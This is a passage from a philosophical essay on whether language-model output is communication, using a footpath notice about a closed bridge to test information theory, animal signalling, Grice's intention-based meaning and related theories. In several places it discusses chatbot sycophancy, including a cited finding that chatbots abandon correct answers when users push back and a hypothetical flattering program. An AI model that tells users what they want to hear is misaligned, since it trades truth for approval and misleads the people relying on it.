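A walker who finds the notice is there on one of 140 days, and the bridge is closed on 95 of them. The chance of closure is therefore 95/140, or about 68%, where it was 10% before the walker saw the notice. The information in favour of closure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

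log₂(0.68 / 0.10) ≈ 2.8 bits

Each bit represents a doubling, so the notice has doubled the chance of closure almost three times. Shannon's own measure averages over every day, including those without a notice. By that measure, the walker starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bridge, and checking the post removes about 0.30 bits. The figures are small because the bridge is usually open, so the walker would usually have guessed right.

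The model that wrote the sentence as sample text would have produced the same words as often on an open day as on a closed one, so the chance of closure stays at 10%, the ratio is 1, and its logarithm is 0 bits. Neither calculation depends on the producer's thoughts. If the hiker, the sensor and the model with data make mistakes at the same rates, their notices carry the same 2.8 bits.

This account leaves out what the words mean. If a prankster put up "The bridge is closed" only on days when the bridge was open, a walker who knew this could be certain on seeing the notice that the bridge was open, so the sentence would carry information that contradicts its meaning. The account also covers far more than anyone would call communication. A swollen river, which is not communicating with anybody, may raise the chance of closure as much as the notice does.

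### Signals: effects with a history

Biologists need a narrower notion, because almost everything an animal does informs some other animal. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as any act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A wolf can tell from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch, but limps did not evolve to inform wolves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the limp as an example of a cue, a trait that others can use although it does not benefit its owner. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* explains that a push is not a signal either, because it moves another animal without relying on any evolved response.

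The honeybee's dance meets all three conditions, whether or not the dancer intends anything. A bee that has found food runs across the comb waggling its body. The angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. Other bees then fly there.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are the textbook example of animal calls that resemble words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024), researchers reported in 1980 that vervets give different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They tend to run up trees at the leopard call, look up and make for the bushes at the eagle call, and stand on two legs and look down at the snake call. Later work found that only the males' calls fit this three-way division well, and some researchers think primates lack the brain system that lets people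 control their voices at will. Both points weaken the likeness to words, but the calls are still signals, because the definition of a signal does not require the caller to choose its call.

An alarm can also be wrong quite often and still be worth heeding. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino points out that a monkey loses little by hiding when there is no eagle, but may die if it ignores a real one. The notice on the post is likewise worth heeding, even though it is false on 45 of the 140 days when it appears.

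Maynard Smith and Harper's definition does not specify what fixes a signal's content, as Ulrich Stegmann observes in *John Maynard Smith’s notion of animal signals*. Taken literally, it also has the awkward consequence of excluding the words and sentences of human languages, because they are not biological adaptations for communication. By that standard, neither the hiker's handwritten notice nor the model's is a signal.

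### How a code can arise without a plan

Words are learned, so the question is whether learning can do for them what evolution does for the bees' signals. The philosopher David Lewis described a game in *Convention* (1969) that helps answer this question, and Skyrms later showed that players can solve the game without reasoning about it.

Suppose a warden can see whether a bridge is open, and a walker further down the path cannot. The warden can raise a red flag or a black one, though neither colour means anything yet, and the walker can cross or turn back. Both gain if the walker crosses an open bridge or turns back from a closed one, and otherwise neither gains. Each day the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. If the warden picks flags at random, the walker succeeds half the time. The walker succeeds every time if both follow the same code, either red for closed and black for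 open, or the reverse. Lewis called each of these codes a signalling system.

Skyrms lets the players learn by drawing balls from urns. The warden has one urn for closed days and another for open days, each holding a red ball and a black ball. The walker has one urn for each colour of flag, each holding a ball marked "cross" and a ball marked "turn back". Every day the warden draws a ball from that day's urn to choose the flag, and the walker draws one from the urn for that flag to choose whether to cross. Both then put their balls back, and if the walker did the right thing, each adds another ball of the same kind.

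Say that on the first day the bridge is closed, the warden draws red, and the walker draws "turn back". The warden's urn for closed days now has two red balls and one black, and the walker's urn for red flags has two "turn back" balls and one "cross". On the next closed day, the chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%.

On an open day the chance of success has dropped to 5/12, or about 42%, because the warden still raises the red flag half the time and the walker now tends to go home on seeing it. The average is only slightly above one half. But each success makes the next a little more likely, and mathematicians have proved that the pair will settle into one of the two signalling systems with probability one. Skyrms remarks that the game can model players with intentions, and equally signalling where "no plausible account of mental life is available".

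The game also fixes the problem that the prankster exposed. Suppose the flags match the bridge perfectly, but the walker has learned the code backwards and always does the wrong thing. The flags carry as much information as they can about the bridge, yet the walker still ends up in the river. For Skyrms, transmission succeeds when the receiver acts as they would have acted had they seen the state for themselves. We can apply this test without knowing what anyone meant.

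However, *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) shows that signalling may fail to evolve when one state is much more likely than the other. If the bridge is open on 90% of days, a walker who always crosses succeeds 90% of the time without looking at the flags. The warden then has nothing to gain by matching flags to the bridge, and both can keep behaving this way indefinitely.

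Language models can also play signaling games. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of model agents started with a set of objects and signals that had no agreed meaning, and could settle on a code only by playing repeatedly. How an agent stored what it had learned affected the language it could invent. These agents are much more sophisticated than urns, since they already had concepts for the objects and only had to attach signals to them. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models playing strategic games sent messages made up only of numbers. The numbers reflected the payoffs of whichever game the models were playing, rather than forming a fixed code.

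### Can training stand in for evolution?

The words "organism" and "evolved" would exclude all of these agents from Maynard Smith and Harper's definition. Biologists have good reasons to include "evolved", since it rules out accidental effects and lets researchers avoid attributing deliberation to animals without evidence. But requiring a history of learning would achieve both aims. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that evolution, learning and deliberate choice are all processes in which the consequences of behaviour reshape the rules behind later behaviour. "Organism" seems even less essential. The definition needs something whose behaviour can change in this way, and biologists wrote it for animals because they study animals.

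Whether a language model has the right sort of history is a harder question. During pre-training, a model improves by matching the next token in its training text, whether or not the text is true. In training on human ratings, by contrast, raters reject an answer because of what it means, so its meaning helps determine which habits the model keeps, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) similarly argues that rewards for getting facts right can give a model's outputs a function that concerns the world and not just the next word.

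*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the comparison to training as a whole, as a form of artificial selection. One important difference is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights in a direction that reduces error. This difference hardly matters here, because the eagle call is a signal if its effect on other monkeys explains why it persists, however the first such call arose.

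A more serious difficulty is that approval does not guarantee success. In the signalling game, the players gain only if the walker's act fits the state of the bridge, but a rater who has never seen the bridge can only reward a notice that looks right. Stone and Stojnić point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) that the reward models used in training, programs that score a chatbot's answers, track the combined preferences of crowd workers rather than the attitudes of the current reader. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they like to hear. When training uses an automatic check, such as whether code runs, the model is rewarded only when it is right, and the parallel with the urns is much closer. So training can replace selection, but only for the kinds of fact that the training scored.

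The definition also requires the receiver's response to have a history. Walkers turn back at "The bridge is closed" because English speakers have mostly used such sentences truthfully. When a model that learned its wording from those speakers produces the same notice, the notice depends on trust the model did nothing to build. Mimicry in animals works in a similar way. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators avoid it only as long as enough coral snakes are around. The model with data is not a mimic of this kind, since its notice appears when the bridge is closed. The sample text is closer to one, although nobody designed it to deceive. If sample sentences filled the posts on footpaths, walkers would stop turning back, even at the hiker's warnings.

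### Receivers: communication completed by the reader

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) sets out the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's definition of communication as a synthesis of three selections: information, utterance and understanding. Information is what is singled out from everything that one could have said, and utterance is the choice of how to put it. In understanding, the receiver distinguishes what the words convey from the act of conveying it and makes sense of both. Communication is complete only when the receiver does this, though the receiver's understanding doesn't have to match the sender's thought, so a notice that nobody reads communicates nothing, even if the hiker wrote it with great care.

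In *Artificial Communication?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2017) used this theory to explain how algorithms can take part in communication without thinking as people do. Esposito's later essay *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* applies the argument to itself. If the essay communicates successfully, it is because readers use the text to produce their own thoughts, which depend on their history and interests, rather than acquiring Esposito's. An algorithm that doesn't think can therefore be a partner in communication if its contributions let people produce information that is relevant to them. Fenoglio, explaining Esposito, adds that the output must be neither random nor fully predictable to its reader.

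Esposito assumes that algorithms understand nothing of the content they process. The theory doesn't need this assumption, since the reader would do the same work even if the program did understand. Esposito also says that an algorithm has no direct access to the world, which is less true of a model connected to a sensor than of a chatbot that has only its training data.

The wind is a harder case for the theory. A walker who finds the blown letters takes them for a notice, understands the sentence, supposes that somebody put it there, and turns back. As far as the walker's understanding goes, this is the same event as reading the hiker's notice. A follower of Luhmann can answer that the wind selected neither information nor an utterance, so two of the three parts are missing. But then they have to explain why a program selects when it picks tokens, while the wind does not when it arranges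 letters. They could say that the program's sentence depends on the request and the sensor's reading, or that training shaped the program to respond in this way. Both are good answers, but they come from the theories of information and signals, not from looking at the receiver.

Fenoglio similarly objects that Luhmann and Esposito explain how a machine's utterance enters communication but not what makes it correct or who answers for it. He fills the gap with the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment, which other people keep track of and can hold the speaker to. Fenoglio calls communication between people and language models asymmetric because only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and a model's output has no standing until people take it up. He holds that these three conditions do not depend on how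 capable the model is, and that better models only make them easier to forget.

The condition about accountability fits the model with data well, since a misled walker would complain to whoever installed the system. The condition about correctness needs more care, because enforcing a standard is different from meeting it. A walker who believes a false notice and never finds out has enforced nothing, but the state of the bridge still makes the notice false. Programs can also do some of the enforcing. A coding agent that rewrites code after it fails a test has applied a standard before anyone reads the code, though Fenoglio could reply that the test matters only because people care whether the code works.

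Although all three of his conditions favour people, his account is not another human-only definition, because he leaves open whether artificial systems could come to hold commitments within future institutions. He does rule out inferring from how well a system performs that it already holds them.

### Information or ideas?

Defenders of the thinking-speaker requirement can accept all of this and reply that it concerns the passing of information, not the communication of ideas. Paul Grice would similarly have objected that natural signs do not communicate in his sense. The philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can tell things, makes the objection more precise. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. On this view, a language model might be like a reliable clock,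 from which we can learn the time even though it does not tell us anything in the way a friend would.

The walker has nevertheless learned something true by reading. To learn the same thing from a swollen river, the walker would have to know how the water level affects the bridge. Understanding the notice requires only English, and its content is the same whether it came from the hiker or from the model with data. The walker has received an idea if an idea is a content that many minds can grasp. If an idea is instead an event in the producer's mind, the sensor had none to pass on, but by Esposito's argument the hiker could not pass one on either, because the hiker's mental events stay in the hiker's head. The remaining difference is that the hiker's notice came from a thought like the walker's and the sensor's did not, which is a real difference but makes the sensor's notice no less true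 and no harder to understand. In *Do Language Models Communicate?*, Perez Leon (2024) goes further and argues that communicative intent is unnecessary even between people, since it is often absent or unreliable there too.

The objection is stronger when the text is not about something like a bridge. Calculating bits requires a set of possible states with probabilities, and the thesis of a philosophical essay is not true on some days and false on others. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible state, so its probability is 1 both before and after anyone reads the proof. By this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would carry log₂(1/1), or 0 bits, the same as the sample notice. The probabilities could instead represent the reader's confidence, but then a mathematician who was already 95% sure of the hypothesis would gain less than a tenth of a bit from the proof, which is a poor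 measure of learning why the hypothesis is true.

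## Communication as intended meaning

A walker who sees that the river is in flood and a walker who reads the hiker's notice may come to the same belief about the bridge, but only the hiker was trying to tell walkers something. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) tried to explain this difference precisely. His account is similar to the thinking-speaker requirement but more careful, and the best arguments that language models do not communicate start from it.

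### Spots, bells and drawings

Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning, natural and non-natural. When a doctor says that a child's spots mean measles, the meaning is natural. The doctor cannot consistently add that the child doesn't have measles, and nobody means measles by the spots. Three rings on a bus bell have non-natural meaning, because the conductor means by them that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has miscounted. Speaker meaning, what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion, is also non-natural.

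Grice rejected the idea that a sign's usual effects explain its non-natural meaning. Most people who see a man put on a tailcoat have learned to conclude that he is going to a dance, but the coat doesn't mean this in the way that a bell on a bus means the bus is full. A defender could add that people must learn the connection from the sign's use in communication, but that would make the definition circular.

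The coat lacks somebody's intention, and Grice used a series of cases to work out which intention communication requires. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but has not told the detective anything, and the trick works only while the intention stays hidden. So a speaker must also want the audience to recognize the intention. Even that is not enough. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly wanted her to believe that John was dead, but the head was enough to convince her whether or not she recognized his intention.

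Grice's last pair of cases isolates what is missing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X will make Mr X suspicious even if he comes across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he takes the person who drew it to be informing him, and not just doodling. Grice held that the drawing means something and the photograph does not. His analysis of speaker meaning therefore has three clauses:

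1. The speaker intends an utterance to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief.
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to help produce the effect.

Philosophers now call this a communicative intention. Grice did not think speakers rehearse this intention, and he denied wanting to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We normally assume that people mean what their words usually convey, and when the meaning is in doubt, we consider what they are trying to do. For example, if a man calls for a pump at a fire, we assume he wants one to put out the fire, not a bicycle pump.

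### Who means what on the footpath

The hiker's notice works like the drawing. Nobody can see the bridge from the post, so the words persuade a walker only because the walker believes somebody put them there to inform people. If the hiker had propped a broken plank from the bridge against the post without a notice, that would have been closer to the photograph. A prankster who wrote the notice knowing that the bridge was open would also satisfy all three clauses, since people can mean what they do not believe.

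Grice was less sure about a case much like the sensor. He felt inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that traffic was to stop, but thought it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. Even so, the case seemed to him to involve "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The sensor's engineer comes closer to satisfying the three clauses, having intended walkers to believe the notice because they took it as a warning.

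An intention of this kind covers only some of what the model with data writes. Whoever connected the model to the sensor intended walkers to learn of closures from whatever the model wrote. But if the notice also recommended a ford half a mile upstream, no person would have intended that, so either the model meant it or no one did. Stone and Stojnić draw a similar distinction in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Engineers who write programs for bank letters, station signs or weather reports decide which data the words must express and how, so the engineers' intentions can account for what the text means, whereas nobody makes those decisions for a chatbot's sentences.

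The sample text and the letters in the wind do not meet the first clause, because nobody intended anyone to form a belief about a bridge. The copyist intended only to reproduce some marks. A copyist who knew that the sheet carried some kind of warning might mean that walkers should take care, but not that the bridge is closed. If a warden had sent the copyist out with the sheet, the warden would mean that the bridge is closed.

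### Codes and clues

Grice's analysis also changes the account of what a reader does. Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory* (2004) describes a code model, in which a communicator encodes a message into a signal and the audience decodes it with an identical copy of the code, as telegraph operators do with Morse. In Wilson and Sperber's inferential model, the communicator provides evidence of an intention to convey something, and the audience infers what it is from that evidence. Speech also involves a code, but the decoded words are only part of the evidence. A walker who reads "The bridge is closed" on a notice cannot tell from the words alone which bridge is meant. The walker infers that it is the one ahead, because a notice on this path about any other bridge would be pointless.

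Wilson and Sperber's account requires only two intentions, one to inform the audience of something and one to inform the audience of that first intention. A guest who quietly leaves an empty glass where the host will see it has the first intention but hides it. A host who notices the glass may conclude that the guest might like a drink. If the guest waves the glass instead, the host can draw the stronger conclusion that the guest *would* like one, because the host can now reason about why the guest bothered to wave it.

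The same reasoning lets readers learn from what a text leaves out. When someone says "I've already written a third of the paper", listeners infer that they have written only a third, because a person who had done more would have said so. Likewise, a walker who reads that a bridge is closed to vehicles will assume that it is open on foot. If a program wrote the notice, that assumption is safe only if the program's omissions depend on the facts and the reader's needs in the way a helpful person's would. Readers therefore have some practical reason to care whether anything like an intention produced the words.

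### The case against intentions in language models

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published the paper that named language models "stochastic parrots". They held that these models represent neither the world nor what a reader is thinking, and that no intention to communicate lies behind their text. Readers find an intention in it anyway, because people can hardly help treating fluent text as someone's message, and Bender and colleagues called the resulting sense of comprehension an illusion. They were writing about programs that did little more than continue text. Stone and Stojnić think the paper only hints at a philosophical basis. They reject its conclusion that the text is meaningless, but they argue more fully that today's chatbots lack communicative intentions.

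Stone and Stojnić's argument begins with what training rewards. A person who means that the bridge is closed aims to get that proposition across, and could use other words to do it. Training scores particular texts in particular conversations, and nothing guarantees that the scores favour texts conveying one proposition over texts conveying another. Stone and Stojnić imagine a flattering program. A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." The program replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Its answers are correct, but training has also given it a tendency to say "yes" whether or not the user is right.

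This shows what training could produce, but not what it did produce. Parents also praise and correct particular remarks, and their children still develop aims that are not about wording. One way to test whether a system keeps to a proposition is to see how it responds when a reader misunderstands. If a walker answers the notice with "So I can still cross on foot?" and the chatbot replies that walkers can't cross either, it has changed the words and kept the proposition. Sycophancy is evidence on the other side. A 2024 study that Stone and Stojnić cite found that chatbots frequently retreat from correct answers when users challenge them, which means giving up the proposition to keep the user's approval. The premise therefore seems true of some models on some topics, and to varying degrees.

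Stone and Stojnić appeal to the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment. Someone who has decided to take the coast road stops considering other routes, and so may miss a better one. They argue that chatbots approximate the best choice according to a learned score, and that it isn't clear this commits them to anything.

The point is weaker against systems that carry out long tasks. Such a system often writes out a plan and then works through it. The plan stays in the text that the model is continuing, so it limits the likely later steps, much as a decision does. In a footnote, Stone and Stojnić grant that such additions may constrain a model's choices, but they deny that this helps the model recognise what the user needs. They add that more complicated systems make the basis of each choice less transparent. But Bratman's notion requires only a constraint on later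 choices, and a lack of transparency makes intentions harder to deny as well as harder to attribute. The better reply is that a system can be committed to a task without being committed to informing anyone. The program that repaired Kelsey Piper's video game had to pursue the repair through several steps, but it could have done so without telling Piper anything.

The last part of their argument concerns recognition. A rater can like an answer without believing it, let alone believing it because they recognise an intention. Stone and Stojnić ask what Grice's demand would amount to as a constraint on a program that scores texts. Clarifying questions do little to show that a chatbot meets it. A chatbot that asks "Do you mean the footbridge or the road bridge?" is adjusting to what the user means, while Grice's second clause is about wanting the user to recognise the *speaker's* intention. A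 test for something close to this would give an agent two ways of producing the same belief, one open and one by stealth, like the handkerchief. If the agent reliably told people openly, even where stealth was easier, that would be some evidence of such an intention. Critics could still attribute the habit to developers who had trained the system to be honest, so the third part of the argument stands up better than the other two.

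### What models represent about the person writing

Bender and colleagues' denial that models represent anything about the other person's mind has held up less well. Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026) reported experiments on whether a model registers what a user wants from a message. In the test messages, users shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some wanted recognition ("I'm proud of this one") and others wanted criticism ("Be blunt"). Both versions ended with the same sentences presenting the object, so only the text before them differed.

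Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal numbers, on 120 such messages. To keep the probe from merely learning vocabulary, Kwon worded each wish in eight ways and always tested on a wording left out of the training. A classifier that used only the words scored 48%, no better than guessing. The probe scored 74% at an early layer of the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 100% at a deeper one. It also scored 100% on five other models and 99% on two models that had only been pre-trained. Kwon then left the wish unstated, so the model had to infer it from a remark that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe still scored between 87% and 95%, but the word-based classifier scored 65%, which suggests that some of the signal was in the vocabulary.

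The models did not always act on what they represented. Kwon counted how often a model replied without unrequested feedback to users who wanted recognition. Kwon then "steered" each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers while it wrote. The pattern came from the difference between the two wishes.

| Model | Gave recognition without unrequested feedback | The same after steering |
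|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The gains are clear for the first three models and within the margin of error for the rest. On the smallest Qwen model, an explicit instruction did nearly as well as steering (93%), while a vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for made the results worse (45%). On two Qwen models, steering also removed most of the feedback that other users had explicitly requested, which fell from 77% to 7% on one and from 80% to 12% on the other. When Kwon tested a different pair of wishes, for sympathy or for help, the probe still worked (71% to 86%), but steering did no better than adding random patterns.

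The models tested were small and open, and a single researcher invented the messages. The largest commercial systems may behave differently. Still, the controls answer the common suspicion that models only react to tell-tale words when they seem to grasp what people want. But they do so only for wishes, which are simpler than beliefs. Stone and Stojnić report that researchers still disagree about whether chatbots track what people believe.

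None of this shows that a model has a communicative intention. A model can represent a user's intention without having one of its own, just as a theatregoer can know what Iago wants without wanting it. Kwon's probe detects what the user wants from the model, not whether the model is trying to get anything across to the user. The result does supply one ingredient of communicative intention, because a speaker who intends an audience to recognise something must in some way represent that audience. A more direct study would look inside a model for the proposition its reply is supposed to convey, and check whether that proposition stays fixed while the model rewords a failed explanation.

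### Infants, animals and station announcers

The argument so far assumes that Grice's three clauses are the right test. Many philosophers doubt this, for reasons unrelated to machines.

In full, the analysis requires people to reason about several layers of intentions and beliefs. Suppose a forager points at the ground to tell his companion that there are tubers there. On the anthropologist Dan Sperber's account, she must grasp that he intends her to believe that he intends her to believe that there are tubers. Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, cites an experiment in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did no better than chance at following stories with that many layers. Yet babies communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, children first clearly show an understanding of false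 beliefs in the standard tests at three and a half or four.

The philosopher Dorit Bar-On, in *Origins of Meaning* (2013), argues that animals *show* others their states of mind through complex behaviour, without intentionally telling them, and that the others recognise these states without reasoning their way to them. Green (2019), in *From Signaling and Expression to Conversation and Fiction*, adds a third kind of meaning, organic meaning, between the two that Grice described. A prairie dog's alarm call means that a predator is near, but it can be false, so it does not mean this in the way that spots mean measles, and the caller needs no intention to communicate. Signals, roughly as biologists define them, have organic meaning, and people may produce them against their will. Blushing is such a signal if it evolved to show that someone knows they have broken a social rule. The sensor's notice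 fits this category well, since it exists to inform and can be wrong.

Some adult uses of language are also hard for Grice to explain. People write diaries that they expect nobody to read. A station announcer can say that the next London train leaves at four without caring whether anyone believes it, and has surely still communicated the time. Grice and his followers reply that a diarist writes for a future or possible reader, and that announcements count as meaning something only in an extended sense, which depends on the standard cases. The second reply is risky for anyone who wants to exclude machines. If the announcer communicates because people who say such things normally mean them, so does a recorded or synthetic voice that says the same. One could say instead that the railway company intends passengers to know the time, but that explanation also applies when the voice is synthetic.

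### Weaker intentions, and whether a machine could have them

Moore thinks Grice's account can survive if we weaken its requirements. Suppose that, before language existed, one forager found a promising patch of ground and needed the digging stick another was carrying. Pointing at the ground would be useless if the other wasn't looking. Jumping up and down would attract attention but leave it unclear what the first forager wanted. Catching the other's eye and then pointing would solve both problems.

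Moore calls the two parts an act of address and a sign. The sign carries the message, and the address makes it overt, because people who deliberately draw attention to what they are doing want others to know about it. The speaker needs only two simple intentions, that the other attend to the gesture and that the other look at the ground, neither of which refers to belief. Moore replaces Grice's third clause with a requirement that the speaker not mean to deceive the audience about the other two. Orang-utans and bonobos appear to come close to this standard when they point out to an experimenter where a tool is hidden.

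Battich rejects the compromise, objecting that the minimal version is unstable and collapses into communication that isn't Gricean. *Great ape interaction* takes the middle position that apes express intentions through their gestures, but not specifically intentions to inform.

A phone that buzzes and then displays "The bridge is closed" produces something like an address and a sign, but nobody would credit it with intentions, since it would do the same in an empty room. Moore's forager adjusts to the other person because the plan depends on a response. An agent built on a language model could also adjust. If its task were to make sure that a warden knew about the closure, it might send a message, telephone if the warden didn't open it, and send a map if the warden seemed to think that the road bridge was closed. Such an agent would treat the warden's attention and understanding as things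 it has to secure, which is much of what Moore asks for, and developers can build it from existing parts. A junior ranger would also do this only because someone set the task, so it would be odd to object to the agent on those grounds.

Battich's worry applies with more force here, however. If the agent differs from the phone because it adjusts to its audience, then an alarm that gets louder until somebody switches it off also adjusts a little, and it is hard to say how much adjustment is enough. Moore also assumes that his foragers have goals, and whether an agent's states count as goals depends on what one thinks a mind requires. Either way, the case for the model with data is much weaker, because it writes one notice when a reading arrives and gets no signal of whether anyone saw it. Even if the program could have minimal intentions, this notice would be poor evidence of one, because the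 intentions of whoever installed the program explain the notice just as well.

### Changing the theory to fit the machines

Some theorists would rather change the theory than keep testing machines against it. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that Gricean pragmatics (the study of how people use and interpret language in context) rests on human-specific assumptions that fit predictive systems poorly. Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic pragmatics, particularly the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats speaking as a problem of choosing the best words.

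A small calculation gives the flavour. Suppose that a bridge is closed either to everyone or to vehicles only, with equal odds, and that a notice can read "closed", which is true in both cases, or "closed to vehicles only". A literal-minded reader who sees "closed" gives each case a probability of 1/2, and one who sees the longer notice is certain. Suppose also that the writer picks among the true notices in proportion to how likely this reader is to end up with the right answer. When only vehicles are barred, the odds of "closed" against the longer notice are 1/2 to 1, so the writer puts up "closed" one time in three. When everyone is barred, the writer always does. A more thoughtful reader who sees "closed" can therefore work out the chance that it applies to everyone:

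1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

The reader has gone from 50% to 75% by considering what else the writer could have written. This puts numbers on the earlier inference from omission.

The calculation does not depend on whether the writer has a mind, which makes it attractive for studying chatbots. It still expresses Grice's first clause mathematically, because the writer in it picks words for their effect on a reader's beliefs. But it does not automatically fit language models. If Stone and Stojnić are right about what training rewards, a model may choose words that raters like rather than words that would give the reader the truth, and the thoughtful reader's 75% would then be unfounded.

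A critic may also object that a theory rewritten so that machines qualify is no longer about the same thing. Stone and Stojnić press a version of this objection against the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires, and that philosophers should remove the human bias from their theories to accommodate it. Stone and Stojnić ask, "What could communicative intentions be if ChatGPT has them?", and find no answer. The objection is fair against anyone who revises the concept and then claims that machines meet Grice's conditions. It is less fair to Gvoždiak, who wants better tools for describing conversations with machines, and who warns that putting models in the place of human speakers distorts how researchers evaluate the models and draws attention away from how people's own use of language is changing.

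The reason for revising Grice's conditions also matters. The station announcer and the pointing orang-utan gave philosophers reasons to loosen them before anyone was defending chatbots as communicators, so a future agent that met the looser conditions would do so legitimately. Loosening them only because a chatbot would otherwise fail is the "no true Scotsman" move in reverse, since it changes the definition to include a favoured case rather than to exclude an unwelcome one.

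## Meaning and ideas in a text nobody meant

Even if language models have no communicative intentions, their sentences might still mean something. Grice's three clauses define only speaker meaning. Sentence meaning is what the words mean in their language and context, whatever their producer had in mind. People learn from an essay mostly through the meaning of its sentences, so whether they can learn from machine-written text in the same way depends largely on whether sentences can have meaning when nobody meant anything by them.

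### The poem on the beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that a text nobody meant has no meaning. They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds squiggles in the sand that spell out the first stanza of William Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker could suppose that someone wrote the lines, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea. If the marks are instead an accident of erosion, Knapp and Michaels say, they only resemble words. Then a small submarine surfaces offshore, and scientists in lab coats climb out, cheering that their experiment has worked. The marks turn out to have authors, so they are language.

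Knapp and Michaels were attacking literary theory. *Against Theory*, Critical Inquiry's page for a book named after their essay, lists among their targets E. D. Hirsch, an "objectivist" about interpretation, and Paul de Man, who held that meaning is indeterminate. Knapp and Michaels thought both sides had wrongly separated a text's meaning from its author's intention, because a text's meaning is "simply identical to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz, 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*). *What if?*, a reply to Michaels, finds a version of this claim in almost every critical text he has published since.

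*Critical Inquiry*'s 2023 forum *Again Theory* returned to the essay after ChatGPT appeared. Katz sums up the original view as holding that ChatGPT's output is not really text and that readers who find meaning in it are deluded. Ted Underwood drew the opposite lesson in his contribution, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. He imagined a graduate student who slept through the forty years after 1982 and woke to find that language models had vindicated cultural theory, which had long treated language as a shared system that shapes what people can think. He found it ironic that humanists trained in that tradition were now siding with the stochastic parrots paper.

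Knapp and Michaels were more cautious about computers than about waves. They wrote in 1982 that whether computers can speak depends on whether computers can have intentions, and that their argument did not help decide this.

The wave lacks both the intentions and the connection with English that an ordinary writer has. If the wind arranged seventeen loose letters, with every letter of the alphabet equally likely in each place, the chance of spelling "The bridge is closed" would be about one in 10²⁴. Nobody believes in luck on that scale, which is why the walker on the beach looks around for an author. A language model, by contrast, writes English because its developers trained it on English. If they had trained it only on Welsh, it would write Welsh. So the wave poem may show that accidental marks are not words, but it cannot show whether that is because they lack intentions or because they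 lack a connection with English.

### An ant and an octopus

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and most people would agree that it has not drawn him. If the track happened to spell Churchill's name, it would not refer to him either.

Putnam argued that having a mind would not by itself have made the ant's picture refer to anything, because a mental picture doesn't refer to anything by itself either. Suppose that people on a planet without trees find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has made a perfect likeness of a tree. Their mental images may be exactly like our mental images of trees, but theirs are not images of trees, because nothing connects them with any tree.

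Putnam thought that a machine that could converse but had no senses would be in the ant's position. It could talk about apples, and would go on in the same way if apples ceased to exist. The model with data is not in that position, because its notice depends, through the sensor, on the bridge. A chatbot with no such connection is harder to classify. It would keep mentioning apples if they ceased to exist, but it mentions them because people who ate apples wrote about them.

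In 2020, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that knows only the patterns of language. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, write to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. When the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages have received similar replies. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

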